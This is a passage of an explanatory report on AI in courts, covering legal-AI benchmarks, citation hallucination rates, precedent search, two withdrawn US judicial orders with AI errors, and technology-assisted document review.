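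### The Korean test of judicial tasks

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), published in May by researchers at Seoul National University and the Korean telecoms company KT, tested how well LLMs recognise such errors. It covers four tasks, chosen partly from the American survey by Jaitley and colleagues and partly from a planning report by South Korea's Supreme Court:

- summarising judgments
- picking the relevant precedents from a list
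- identifying the legal issues
- linking evidence to the claims it is meant to prove

For each task, the researchers tested up to eight risks. They gave the model a legal text and a statement about it, and the model had to accept or reject the statement. They tested for omission by removing something legally essential from a correct answer, and for hallucination by inserting an invented fact, case or statute. One annotator wrote the items, a former judge checked that the instructions were realistic, and three attorneys reviewed every text and label. The test has 1,414 true-or-false items from ten areas of law.

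The researchers tested 13 models: three from OpenAI, four from Korean developers and six others that anyone can download. They scored the answers with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). For "yes" answers, P (precision) is the share of the model's yeses that were right, and R (recall) is the share of the correct statements that it accepted. They calculated F1 for "no" answers in the same way and averaged the two scores. A perfect model scores 1. If half the statements are correct, a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 0.33.

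| Risk | What the model has to do | Mean of 13 models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Reject an answer that lacks something legally essential | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Statutory misapplication | Reject the use of a wrong provision | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Overcompliance | Stay correct when the question is leading | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Stay correct when the wording changes | 0.66 | 0.92 |
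| Nondeterminism | Stay correct when asked the same thing five times | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Adjudicative overreach | Reject a statement that takes over the judge's decision | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Demographic bias | Stay correct when a party's gender, nationality or social status changes | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Hallucination | Reject invented facts, cases or statutes | 0.71 | 0.93 |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 0.835. It was good at rejecting invented details but poor at noticing omissions. The highest score for omission was only 0.61, from one of KT's own models, which may have gained a little from answering "no" more often than the others.

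The models did best at summarising, with 74% of answers right on average, compared with 71% in evidence analysis, 68% in identifying issues and 57% in choosing precedents. GPT-5.4 scored 88%, 85%, 84% and 78% on these tasks, in that order. Where an item had several versions or repetitions, it counted as right only if the model got all of them right.

The models did well on summarising on average, but their accuracy varied widely with the type of error. They were right 86% of the time when a summary contained invented information and 60% of the time when it left something out. For omissions, always giving the more common answer would have scored 58%.

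For example, in one judgment in the test, the Korean Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to understand it. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, accepted a summary that gave this result correctly but left out the evidence of incapacity and the court's answer to the lower court's reasoning, which another judge would need to decide whether the precedent applied. GPT-4o accepted a summary that included an argument for a different legal outcome, which is adjudicative overreach.

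The test used true-or-false questions, so none of the models wrote a summary. It shows whether a model detects that a given text is incomplete, but not how often the model's own summaries leave things out. The questions may also be unfair to the models, because at least some ask whether a summary is accurate, and a lawyer could reasonably call a short, incomplete summary accurate.

The models did worst when they had to reject incomplete lists of precedents. They were right only 33% of the time, although always giving the more common answer would have scored 76%. The explanation may be similar here, with the models accepting the lists because every case on them was relevant.

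Some models also tended to answer yes whatever the question. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 97% of statements and the Korean model A.X-3.1-Light practically all of them, so their low omission scores are weak evidence of a specific problem with omissions. GPT-5.4 answered yes about half the time, so its weakness on omissions is more likely to be real. But its omission score of 58% is based on 180 answers about 36 source items, and has a sampling error of at least seven percentage points either way.

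The test conditions were also far from those of a modern court tool. The models had to answer in one word, so they could not work step by step, which improves many models' answers. At least seven of the 13 models are small, with 12 billion adjustable numbers or fewer, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models. The summarising task used published judgments, in which a judge had already put the facts in order, whereas a raw fraud file is much longer and unsorted. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to the tools that courts might buy today. The gap between spotting inventions and spotting omissions deserves more weight, because a better-designed experiment in medicine also found it.

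### Why software struggles to find what is missing

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI-written notes of medical consultations. They took notes that matched the transcript, removed one known fact from some and added or altered a fact in others. They had eight AI checker designs read the transcript and score the notes. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip, the checkers achieved 0.79 to 0.94 at telling flawed notes from intact ones when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one had been removed.

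Their explanation is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to examine, because an omission leaves no text. Rewording the question and voting among several answers did not produce usable results. The checker did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the version that caught the most flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the sound ones.

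Two leading models also often disagreed about how much each detail mattered, with their grades matching only slightly more often than expected by chance. A different pair of models, given written criteria, agreed fairly well. Courts would probably get more reliable summaries by specifying what a summary must contain (every warning, every request for advice, every denial) than by asking for the key points.

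People leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes, drawn from two collections, with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind in the larger collection. It is therefore fair to compare an AI summary with one written by a law clerk or a barrister. A barrister's summary has one advantage: the judge knows which side the barrister represents and where to be suspicious.

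*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers checking AI summaries, which also starts by listing the facts. It came out of work by the University of New Hampshire and the legal software company Nextpoint. A deposition is testimony that a witness gives under oath before trial, mainly in American civil cases, and its transcript often runs to hundreds of pages. The prototype extracts every self-contained fact from the transcript and records the page and line where it appears. A model then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing.

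The lawyer can use this list to compare two competing summaries or to check a single one. For two summaries, the screen shows in different colours the facts they share and those that only one contains, and it lists the facts missing from both. For a single summary, it lists the missing facts and flags weak citations. One summary, for example, mentioned a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited passage confirmed the amount but did not specify life insurance, so the tool marked the citation as insufficient. A reader could easily miss this typical distortion because the amount is correct.

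For the fraud file, such a list would show "director forwarded the warning to the solicitor, 5 March" as missing, with a link to the email, so the judge could find the gap without already knowing about it. But an LLM also writes the list. If it overlooks the email, the email will be missing from both the summary and the list, and the judge may trust the summary more because it has passed a check. A complete list of facts from 5,000 pages would also be very long, and someone would have to decide which matter. The researchers would like users to be able to mark facts as vital, which would leave that choice with the lawyer or judge.

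Farzi and colleagues set up the prototype with nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines each, and models that are now old. They demonstrated how it works but did not report a trial with lawyers, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people catch more errors or finish sooner.

### Is summarising low-risk?

The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published new AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. The first edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), opened with a ban on delegating judicial decisions. It was meant to raise awareness of the risks while encouraging judges to explore safe uses, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The second edition encourages judges to use AI to support the administration of justice,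 as long as the use fits judicial principles.

An appendix to the guidelines gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator whose organisation tracks court cases with invented citations, told Mach that lawyers and adjudicators keep asking him which tasks belong in which category. The guidelines do not normally require judges to disclose their own use of AI, just as they do not require them to disclose help from a law clerk or a grammar checker. Courts, however, must be open about which tools they use and be prepared to explain how they evaluated and approved them.

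A week later the legal ethics scholar Amy Salyzyn published *Summarize This?* (2026), a column on one feature of the guidelines, in which she credited the Council for engaging thoughtfully with the subject. The question in her title is hard to answer with a list of tasks, because "summarising" can mean shortening a published judgment or reducing a whole body of evidence to ten pages.

There is a reasonable case for treating summaries as low-risk. Judges have long relied on memos from law clerks and written arguments from advocates. A summary doesn't decide anything, and the judge can open any references it includes. The English guidance accepts the use of AI for summaries. British Columbia's Court of Appeal is considering AI for summaries and automatic transcription, according to Canadian Lawyer.

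The objection to having AI summarise a case file is the same one behind Quebec's ban on normative selection, that choosing what to leave out means deciding what is relevant. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), the Quebec guidelines still allow judges to use AI to find information in a specified set of sources. Guidance from Canada's Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs treats administration, legal analysis and research as lower-risk, but does not cover matters related to evidence because they are more complex.

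This last division seems the most useful for summaries. A published judgment is available to everyone, and lawyers on both sides can correct a judge who has misunderstood it. If a tool misrepresents an advocate's written argument, the advocate will probably notice at the hearing. But if only the judge has seen an AI summary of the evidence, nobody else can correct it. It makes sense to call that use low-risk only if the judge also reads the evidence.

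### What a summary saves if the judge must read the documents

In England and Wales the judge has to read the underlying documents, which removes most of the obvious time saving from a summary. Reading a 5,000-page file at two minutes a page takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Reading a ten-page summary instead would save nearly all of that time, but a judge who must read the whole file saves none of it and has to check the summary as well. If the summary has 200 sentences and each takes two minutes to compare with its source, checking it adds almost seven hours.

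In a trial that lasts for months, a summary can still make up seven hours by helping the judge decide what to read first and find passages again. These savings are much smaller than four weeks, so a court that reports large time savings from AI summaries should explain what its judges no longer read.

An older experiment suggests that highlighting may suit the English rule better than summarising. In a study published in 2024, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI assistance with a legal task. Highlighting the important passages cut the time they needed by 30%, while summaries alone brought no gain. The tools were weaker than today's, and the participants were not judges. Still, the result makes sense, because highlighting keeps readers in the source, whereas a summary gives them an extra text to read and compare with it. Highlighting also carries a risk, since a judge may skim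 an email that the tool has left unmarked, but the email is still there to read.

The saving also depends on what "underlying documents" means. Judges in long civil trials do not usually read the whole file before the hearing. They read the documents on the advocates' reading list, and others as the parties refer to them. If the rule covers only the documents on which the judge's decision will rest, a tool could summarise the thousands of pages that nobody has asked the judge to read. An imperfect summary of those pages may be better than no knowledge of them, and it might lead the judge to the director's email. The judge would then have to read the email itself and raise it with both sides before relying on it.

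## Searching for precedent

The case file gives a judge the facts but not the law, much of which, in England and Wales, comes from earlier judgments. Searching these judgments is harder for an AI tool than searching a case file, because a judgment that matches the judge's question almost word for word may have no legal force.

### What makes a past case an authority

An authority is a source of law, such as an earlier decision, that a court must follow or may rely on. The binding part of a decision is the rule that the court needed to reach its result. Lawyers call the judges' other remarks about the law obiter, meaning "said in passing". Later courts may find these remarks persuasive but do not normally have to follow them.

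The rank of the court also matters. Supreme Court decisions bind all the lower courts in England and Wales, and Court of Appeal decisions bind the High Court and the Crown Court, but a Crown Court ruling binds no other court. A decision can stop being binding if a higher court overrules it or Parliament changes the law it applied. The facts of the two cases must also be similar enough. A judge who finds an important difference can "distinguish" the earlier case, which means declining to apply it without doubting that it was right.

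The finance director's case depends on the law of dishonesty, which involves all of this. From 1982, criminal courts followed the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Ghosh*, which allowed a conviction only if the defendant had realised that ordinary people would regard the conduct as dishonest. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). But *Ivey* was a gambler's civil claim against a casino, and the court could decide the claim without settling the criminal test, so its remarks about *Ghosh* were strictly obiter. In *R v Barton and Booth* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that criminal courts must follow *Ivey* anyway. A judge directing the jury in the director's trial must therefore follow *Ivey* and *Barton* rather than *Ghosh*, even though 35 years of judgments apply *Ghosh*.

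*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) proposes a standard for legal AI with the same requirements. Under this standard, an authority supports a legal claim only if it exists, backs the claim, applies to the situation, is current, and has the rank that the AI's answer gives it. A citation that fails only one of these conditions can still mislead a court.

### How a search ranks cases

Many tools that use retrieval-augmented generation choose which passages to fetch by similarity of meaning, in these steps:

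1. The software converts each passage of every judgment into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It converts the judge's question into a list of the same length.
3. It compares the question *q* with each passage *p*, often by cosine similarity, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|). The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the lists. A score near 1 means very similar text, and a score near 0 means unrelated text.
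4. It passes the highest-scoring passages, perhaps twenty, to the LLM, which writes the answer.

Suppose the judge asks whether the jury must find that the director realised other people would think his conduct dishonest. The question nearly paraphrases the abandoned part of *Ghosh*, so passages from *Ghosh* and the cases that applied it will score very well. The 2017 change in the law does not lower their scores, because the text of the 1982 judgment has not changed and its rejection is recorded in a different document.

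Similarity is also a poor guide to which part of a judgment binds. A judge may set out the losing side's argument in a paragraph that reads like a statement of the law, and when the software splits the judgment into passages, the sentence rejecting that argument may end up in the next passage. The court's rank usually doesn't affect the wording either, so a trial judge and the Supreme Court can describe dishonesty in the same terms.

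Searching by similarity works best for facts, but even there it can mislead. A search for fraud by false invoices will readily find other invoice frauds, including many cases that concern only sentencing. It could miss *Ivey*, which sets the governing test for dishonesty, because that case is about a card game.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes further problems. Similar words may state different rules in different places or periods, and a rule may apply only under a special condition. Even when the search finds an exception to a general rule, the LLM may still state the general rule if its training data contained far more text about the rule than about the exception.

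Designers can reduce these errors by storing the court, date and later treatment of each judgment as separate data and using them to rank the results, as Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend. The treatment data is the hardest to provide because someone has to keep it up to date. Commercial legal publishers do this in citators, databases that record whether later courts followed, distinguished or overruled each case. A court buying a tool should find out whether it uses this information to rank results or only displays it beside them.

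### Four errors

A search tool could give the judge in the director's trial bad law in four ways:

- **An invented case.** The answer cites a 2019 Court of Appeal decision that no court ever gave.
- **A misgrounded citation.** The answer cites *Barton* for a rule that a director who consults an auditor cannot be dishonest. The case is real but contains no such rule.
- **An overruled or non-binding case.** The answer accurately describes *Ghosh* and presents it as current law, or treats another Crown Court judge's ruling as binding.
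- **A controlling case not found.** The answer accurately describes ten cases on dishonesty but mentions neither *Ivey* nor *Barton*.

A judge can catch the invented case by looking it up and the misgrounded citation by reading *Barton*. To find the problem with *Ghosh*, the judge has to look at later cases, because the judgment is genuine and the tool describes it accurately. When a case is missing from the results, the judge has nothing to check, as with the email missing from the fraud summary.

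### Recall and precision

Suppose 40 authorities are relevant to the dishonesty ruling, and the tool returns 40 cases, of which 34 are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant authorities that the tool found, 34/40 or 85%. Precision is the share of its results that are relevant, also 34/40 or 85%.

Although the two figures are equal, the missing authorities are more harmful than the irrelevant cases. The judge can read the 6 irrelevant cases and discard them, but has no way of knowing that 6 authorities are missing. We can calculate recall here only because the example gives the total of 40. In real research nobody knows the total, so a supplier can measure recall only on test questions for which experts have already compiled a complete list of authorities.

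Recall also counts all cases equally. The judge loses little if the 6 missing cases only repeat points made in the other 34, but if one of them is *Barton*, the jury may hear the wrong test for dishonesty. A similarity search is most likely to miss cases whose facts and wording differ from the question, as those of *Ivey* do, so the chance of missing such a case is higher than the overall 15%.

A second search can help the judge estimate how many relevant cases are still missing. Suppose it also finds 34 relevant cases, including 29 that the first search found. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is 34 × 34 / 29, or about 40. Together the searches found 39 different cases, so about one is still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

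If both searches tend to miss the same cases, their results will overlap heavily and the estimated total will be too low, falsely reassuring the judge. Two AI tools that rank by similarity may well have this problem. A keyword search or a textbook is a better second source because it selects cases differently.

### The first measurements

The best-known error rates come from systems that are now old. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked four LLMs direct questions about randomly selected American federal cases, without giving them a database to search. ChatGPT 4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases, but they often accepted false legal assumptions in the questions.

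*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) also found that models were weak on precedents. A law graduate checked every legal reference in 189 answers by three older models, which again had no search. The models got 295 of 441 references to precedents wrong (66.9%), but only 381 of 2,575 references to statutes (14.8%). Part of the gap may be because the instructions for a third of the answers included the relevant statutes but no precedents.

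Magesh and colleagues then tested whether retrieval solved the problem, as some legal publishers had advertised. They put more than 200 questions, fixed in advance, to the research tools of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less than GPT-4 did without a legal database. LexisNexis's tool was the most accurate, with 65% of its answers correct, compared with 42% for Westlaw's.

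In response to a trial question outside the main results, the LexisNexis tool gave the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Like *Ghosh*, *Casey* is a real and famous case that is no longer good law.

Magesh and colleagues published the final version in 2025, and its percentages still circulate widely. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that they appear to describe older versions of the products, but it also cites *US v. Farris* as a reason not to dismiss them entirely. In that case, decided in April 2026, a federal appeal court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI tool, apparently after August 2025. One brief is enough to show that such errors still reach courts, but not to estimate how often.

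### Tests from 2026

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often chatbots invent citations. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. The rate of false citations fell from about 25% in early models to 1.23% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since released better models, but the increase is a reason to test each new version before a court adopts it.

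They then built a test for software that looks for bad citations. It consists of 1,000 short excerpts from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed and 300 short LLM-written statements of what a case decided. The researchers planted errors in half the excerpts. They gave LLM agents, which can run a series of searches before answering, access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of American judgments. The table shows the share of planted errors that two of the agents found in the 390 texts reserved for testing. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, ran on the company's Opus 4.8 model.

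| Type of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated decision | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| **All errors (recall)** | **84.4%** | **62.8%** |
| **Warnings that were correct (precision)** | **40.8%** | **76.1%** |

GPT-5 found more of the errors than Claude Code but gave many more false warnings. In a set of documents with 100 bad citations, GPT-5 would flag about 84 of them and about 120 good ones. Claude Code would flag about 63 bad citations and 20 good ones. In ordinary briefs, where errors are much rarer than in this test, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

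Many false warnings came from gaps in the database. The test texts included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them as false, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds. Gaps also explain the poor results on page numbers, which for many American cases appear only in the commercial databases. A court with a Westlaw subscription could therefore expect better results from the same models. But full briefs could be harder to check than the excerpts used in the test. The excerpts typically had only two citations each, and GPT-5 still reached its limit of 30 steps on almost 30% of them. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

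The five error types don't cover overruled or missing cases, so even a perfect score would not protect the judge in the director's trial from the *Ghosh* mistake.

Taranukhin and Shwartz address that gap, but so far only in a small demonstration. They wrote six legal questions and three answers to each by hand, then compared 42 legal claims with their sources. One answer to each question applied the usual rule. By the researchers' own labels, all six of these answers passed the checks on whether the source was real and on topic, but five failed the full test. One gave a 30-day appeal deadline for a person who had lost a case against a US government department. The cited rule does give 30 days for disputes between private parties, but the next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is involved. The researchers chose the questions to produce such failures and tested no AI system, so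 the result shows that ordinary citation checks can miss these errors but doesn't measure how common they are.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law, using 18 combinations of models and search methods. It sorts errors into 27 types, including confusing the rank of sources. Even the best combination made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs. Of the runs in which agents answered a closed question correctly, 68% still contained an error about the law or its application. Judges have to give reasons, so they cannot rely on the answer alone.

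The 89% figure counts any error at any stage of the work, including intermediate steps, so it does not estimate how often a court's search tool would be wrong. The researchers also made the test hard on purpose. Of the closed questions, they kept only those that six earlier models had each failed four times. Another AI system marked the work. Chinese law relies mainly on statutes, and the researchers acknowledge that common-law courts may see other errors, such as confusing binding with persuasive precedents.

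There is much less evidence on errors that are harder for a judge to detect, such as omitting a relevant precedent or relying on an overruled one. In the Korean TriBench-Ko test, models did worst at rejecting incomplete lists of precedents, but the test supplied the lists and did not have models search for cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, but it gives no rate.

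### Two American orders withdrawn in 2025

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that their staff had introduced by using AI. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, was hearing a claim by shareholders that the drug company CorMedix had misled them. On 30 June his court published an opinion refusing to dismiss the claim.

The company's lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July. According to Senator Grassley's (2025) demand for an explanation, their letter identified three kinds of error. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the cited sources. It included quotations from earlier decisions that did not contain them. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss certain claims that they had dismissed. The last error is especially serious because it makes a decision that supports one side appear to support the other.

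In his reply, Neals (2025) explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His office had banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had given the rule only orally. Staff normally checked the citations in every draft, but someone had published this early draft by mistake. He removed it on 23 July and put the ban in writing. His corrected opinion of 19 August reached the same result.

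By then, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the flawed opinion to support their own claim, according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). The shareholders withdrew the citation after the defence lawyers pointed out the errors. An AI mistake in a judgment can do more damage than one in a lawyer's brief, because the judgment is itself a precedent, and databases and AI tools may copy it before anyone corrects it.

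The other case was a dispute between a teachers' union and Mississippi officials. A law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft a temporary order, which the court issued on 20 July. The order misquoted state law and referred to people who had no part in the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The defendants asked for a correction, and the judge replaced the order on 23 July. Wingate (2025) admitted that this draft, too, had missed the normal review. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printed copy of each case it cites.

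Both judges had sensible review procedures that their staff failed to use. The cases therefore do not show whether careful review would have found the errors, though several were the kind that checking the source would reveal.

### Will the opposing lawyers catch the mistake?

A common reply to these worries is that courts are adversarial, so any mistake that matters will hurt one side, and that side's lawyers will find it. The two withdrawn orders partly support this, since in both cases the defence lawyers found the errors and the judge withdrew the order within days of hearing from them.

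But the lawyers found the errors only after the court had issued its order, and in the CorMedix case that took three weeks. They also had good reason to look, because they had lost and the opinion attributed words to their clients that the clients had not used. The side that wins has much less reason to check the judge's citations.

Lawyers can also find some errors more easily than others. They can look up a case that the judge or the other side cites, but a missing case is harder to find. Barristers in England and Wales must take reasonable steps to put all the relevant authorities before the court, including those that hurt their client. This duty is a real safeguard in a well-funded trial, but it is weaker if both sides rely on the same AI search, because both may then miss the same case. It does not help when a judge finds a case privately and first mentions it in the judgment, because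 only an appeal may then be able to correct the mistake.

Liu and colleagues cite several American decisions in which courts recognised that opposing lawyers, clerks and judges are badly placed to check citations for the person who filed them. Proving that a case does not exist can take longer than inventing it. Lawyers who filed false citations have blamed a lack of time, and their opponents may be just as busy.

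The reply is weakest when a party has no lawyer. Criminal legal aid would usually pay for the finance director's barrister in the Crown Court, but civil legal aid rarely covers defending a company's fraud claim, so he may have to represent himself there. He would probably not know that *Ivey* replaced *Ghosh*, and he would have no citator. He might also use a chatbot to prepare his case. By November 2026 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 2,000 court decisions about AI-fabricated material, more than 800 of them involving lawyers. Hicks reports that most of the decisions involved people representing themselves.

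A judge in such a case may receive false citations from the director and get no help finding mistakes in the court's own research. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge and court staff may be the only people able to check the law. Free access to judgments helps somewhat. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal's remark that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Such a search can catch invented cases but not the other three errors.

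### A check for each error

The English judicial guidance does not recommend AI for legal research. A judge who uses it anyway, or who receives a lawyer's AI-assisted argument, needs a different check for each kind of error. The first three rows of the table below largely follow a list by Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, the charity that runs CourtListener.

| Error | Check | What the check cannot show |
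|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the reference in a database of judgments | Whether the case supports the point |
| Misgrounded citation | Read the cited passage and the text around it | Whether the case is still good law |
| Overruled or non-binding case | Use a citator, and check the court's rank and whether it needed the rule for its decision | Whether a more important case exists |
| Controlling case not found | Search again by a different method, consult a textbook and ask both sides | That nothing is missing |

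Software can do most of the first check. CourtListener's free Citation Lookup opens the case that a citation refers to, and a version for developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. If the lookup fails, the judge should try another database before concluding that the case is fake, because a lookup can fail on a correct citation, as happened with 132 citations in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

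Reading the case is slower, but an AI tool can help by opening the judgment at the right paragraph. Wingate's rule that staff must print every cited case helps here only if someone reads the printouts. An AI checker can suggest which citations to read first, but its recall in the experiment was 84% at best, so it should not decide which ones the judge may skip.

American judges depend on commercial citators to see how later courts have treated a case. The Free Law Project is building a free citator with AI, but it was still in testing in November 2026. If a citator lists a case as "considered" by a later court, that court might have approved of it or seriously doubted it, so the judge still has to read the later decision.

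Looking up the cases an AI search returns cannot reveal a case it missed, but on settled questions the judge can consult a textbook or official guide instead. Legal textbooks group cases by legal rule, so *Ivey* and *Barton* appear under dishonesty even though *Ivey* concerns a card game. Crown Court judges also have the Crown Court Compendium, an official guide with example jury directions. If an AI search returns ten cases on dishonesty but omits *Ivey* and *Barton*, it has failed, and the judge can discover this in a few minutes by checking the guide.

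Textbooks are less help with a new question, such as whether a director was dishonest if he relied on an AI system that had approved the supplier. For such a question, the judge can give both sides the list of cases found and invite them to add to it before the ruling. If the director has no lawyer, the judge should also search by keyword and look up the later cases that cite each important result, because the company's lawyers may be the only people in court who could name any missing cases.

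## Analysing evidence and finding inconsistencies

Once the judge knows the legal test for dishonesty, the court must still use the documents and the witnesses' accounts to work out what the finance director knew. Long before the trial, investigators use software to help decide which of several million documents anyone will read. Other tools then compare the selected documents with each other and with what the witnesses say.

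### Sorting millions of documents

In predictive coding, the most common form of technology-assisted review, an algorithm learns from the lawyers' sample decisions and scores the remaining documents for relevance, as PLC Magazine's *Using AI disclosure roundtable discussion* (2026) explains. In the director's case, it might learn that his emails with the accounts department about new suppliers are usually relevant and that canteen menus never are. The lawyers typically correct a batch of its predictions, have it rank everything again, and repeat this until they find few errors in new batches. They then choose a cut-off score and read only a random sample of the documents below it.

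That sample shows roughly how much the software has missed. Suppose the prosecution has a million documents. The software ranks 60,000 above the cut-off, and lawyers read them all and find that 45,000 are relevant. They then read a sample of 2,000 from the other 940,000 and find 10 relevant ones, or 0.5%. At that rate the discarded set contains 4,700 relevant documents, so the estimated recall is 45,000 / (45,000 + 4,700), or about 91%. Because the estimate rests on only ten documents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

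Lawyers who read everything also miss relevant documents, and technology-assisted review can achieve higher recall and precision than they do. But a good overall figure is weak evidence about any one document. The sample of 2,000 has about a 1 in 470 chance of including a particular discarded email, such as the auditor's assurance about the supplier. The training may also make this email more likely to fall below the cut-off, because the prosecution's lawyers may have marked similar emails as irrelevant if they did not yet know that the director would rely on the auditor.

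The best-documented British example comes from the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes the most serious fraud and bribery. It tried AI in its investigation of the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which involved 30 million documents and was the first criminal case in the UK to use AI, according to the SFO's *AI powered robo lawyer helps step up the SFO's fight against economic crime* (2018). The software looked only for material that might be legally privileged, such as confidential advice from lawyers, rather than for all relevant documents. Barristers had previously picked out this material by hand, as Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers* reported. The software could process more than half a million documents a day, or all 30 million in about two months, while a barrister reading one document a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 60,000 days.

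The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) then adopted a commercial product, OpenText Axcelerate, for its new cases. SFO staff later found an "encoding issue" that changed how some words appeared in documents loaded into the system. The SFO says it has corrected the fault, which took some months, and has told all the relevant defendants. A fault like this can cause a search to miss documents without anyone noticing, because software searching for a supplier's name won't find it where the name is garbled.

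Missed material can surface years after a trial. In March 2026 the SFO said a review of old cases had found material that it should have disclosed to a defendant, though it maintained that the conviction was sound (Crosby, *SFO Backs Conviction After Finding Undisclosed Material*, 2026). Case files are also growing. The average SFO case had about six million documents in 2017, and the largest live case in January 2025 had about 48 million (Spotlight on Corruption, *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure*). The SFO plans to spend more on technology-assisted review and AI in 2026–27 (New Law Journal, *Technology push to assist in capture of fraudsters & fakers*, 2026). It also used technology-assisted review the previous year, but its annual report gives few details (HSF Kramer, *The SFO publishes its 2025-26 annual report*).

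Judges mostly meet these tools when the parties argue about them. In a civil case described in HSF Kramer's *Manual disclosure review ordered due to concerns over party's computer-assisted review* (2018), the claimants indicated that people would review every document containing the agreed keywords, but used computer-assisted review for some of the work without consulting the defendants. The court ordered a manual review. Similar disputes are likely in criminal cases. Lawyers told Law360 that the disclosure reforms of 2026 could ease the burden on investigators but would probably also change what prosecutors and defence lawyers fight about (*AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics*). A judge ruling on such a dispute needs to know how the lawyers trained the software, how many discarded documents they sampled and what they found.

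### How software looks for contradictions

Suppose the director told investigators that nobody had raised a problem with the supplier before April. The file contains his email of 5 March forwarding the accounts clerk's warning to the company's solicitor. A person who reads the interview on Monday and the email three weeks later may not connect them. Software can look for such conflicts in five steps:

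1. An LLM breaks the documents into short statements that make sense on their own, each with its speaker, date and page. "He told me then" has to become "the finance director told the clerk on 4 March".
2. The software pairs the statements.
3. A filter removes pairs that probably concern different things. It often does this by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that precedent search also uses.
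4. A classifier or an LLM judges whether both statements in each remaining pair could be true.
5. The screen shows each suspected contradiction beside the two original passages, so that a person can check it.

An error in an early step affects all the later ones. The LLM may create a false contradiction between two witnesses who give different dates if it drops the "I think" from one witness's date, or hide a real contradiction if it attributes a statement to the wrong person.

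*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) presents and tests a system that works largely in this way. For each sentence, its filter keeps up to five of the most similar sentences. A small language model labels each pair as a contradiction or not, and GPT-4o then checks the likely contradictions and doubtful cases. If the two models' labels differ, the system uses the one with the higher confidence.

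The researchers generated 50 business documents for a fictional aerospace company and planted contradictions in them, such as two different deadlines for the same report. Human reviewers noticed the contradictions in only 43% of cases, which is a good reason to try software even if it makes many mistakes.

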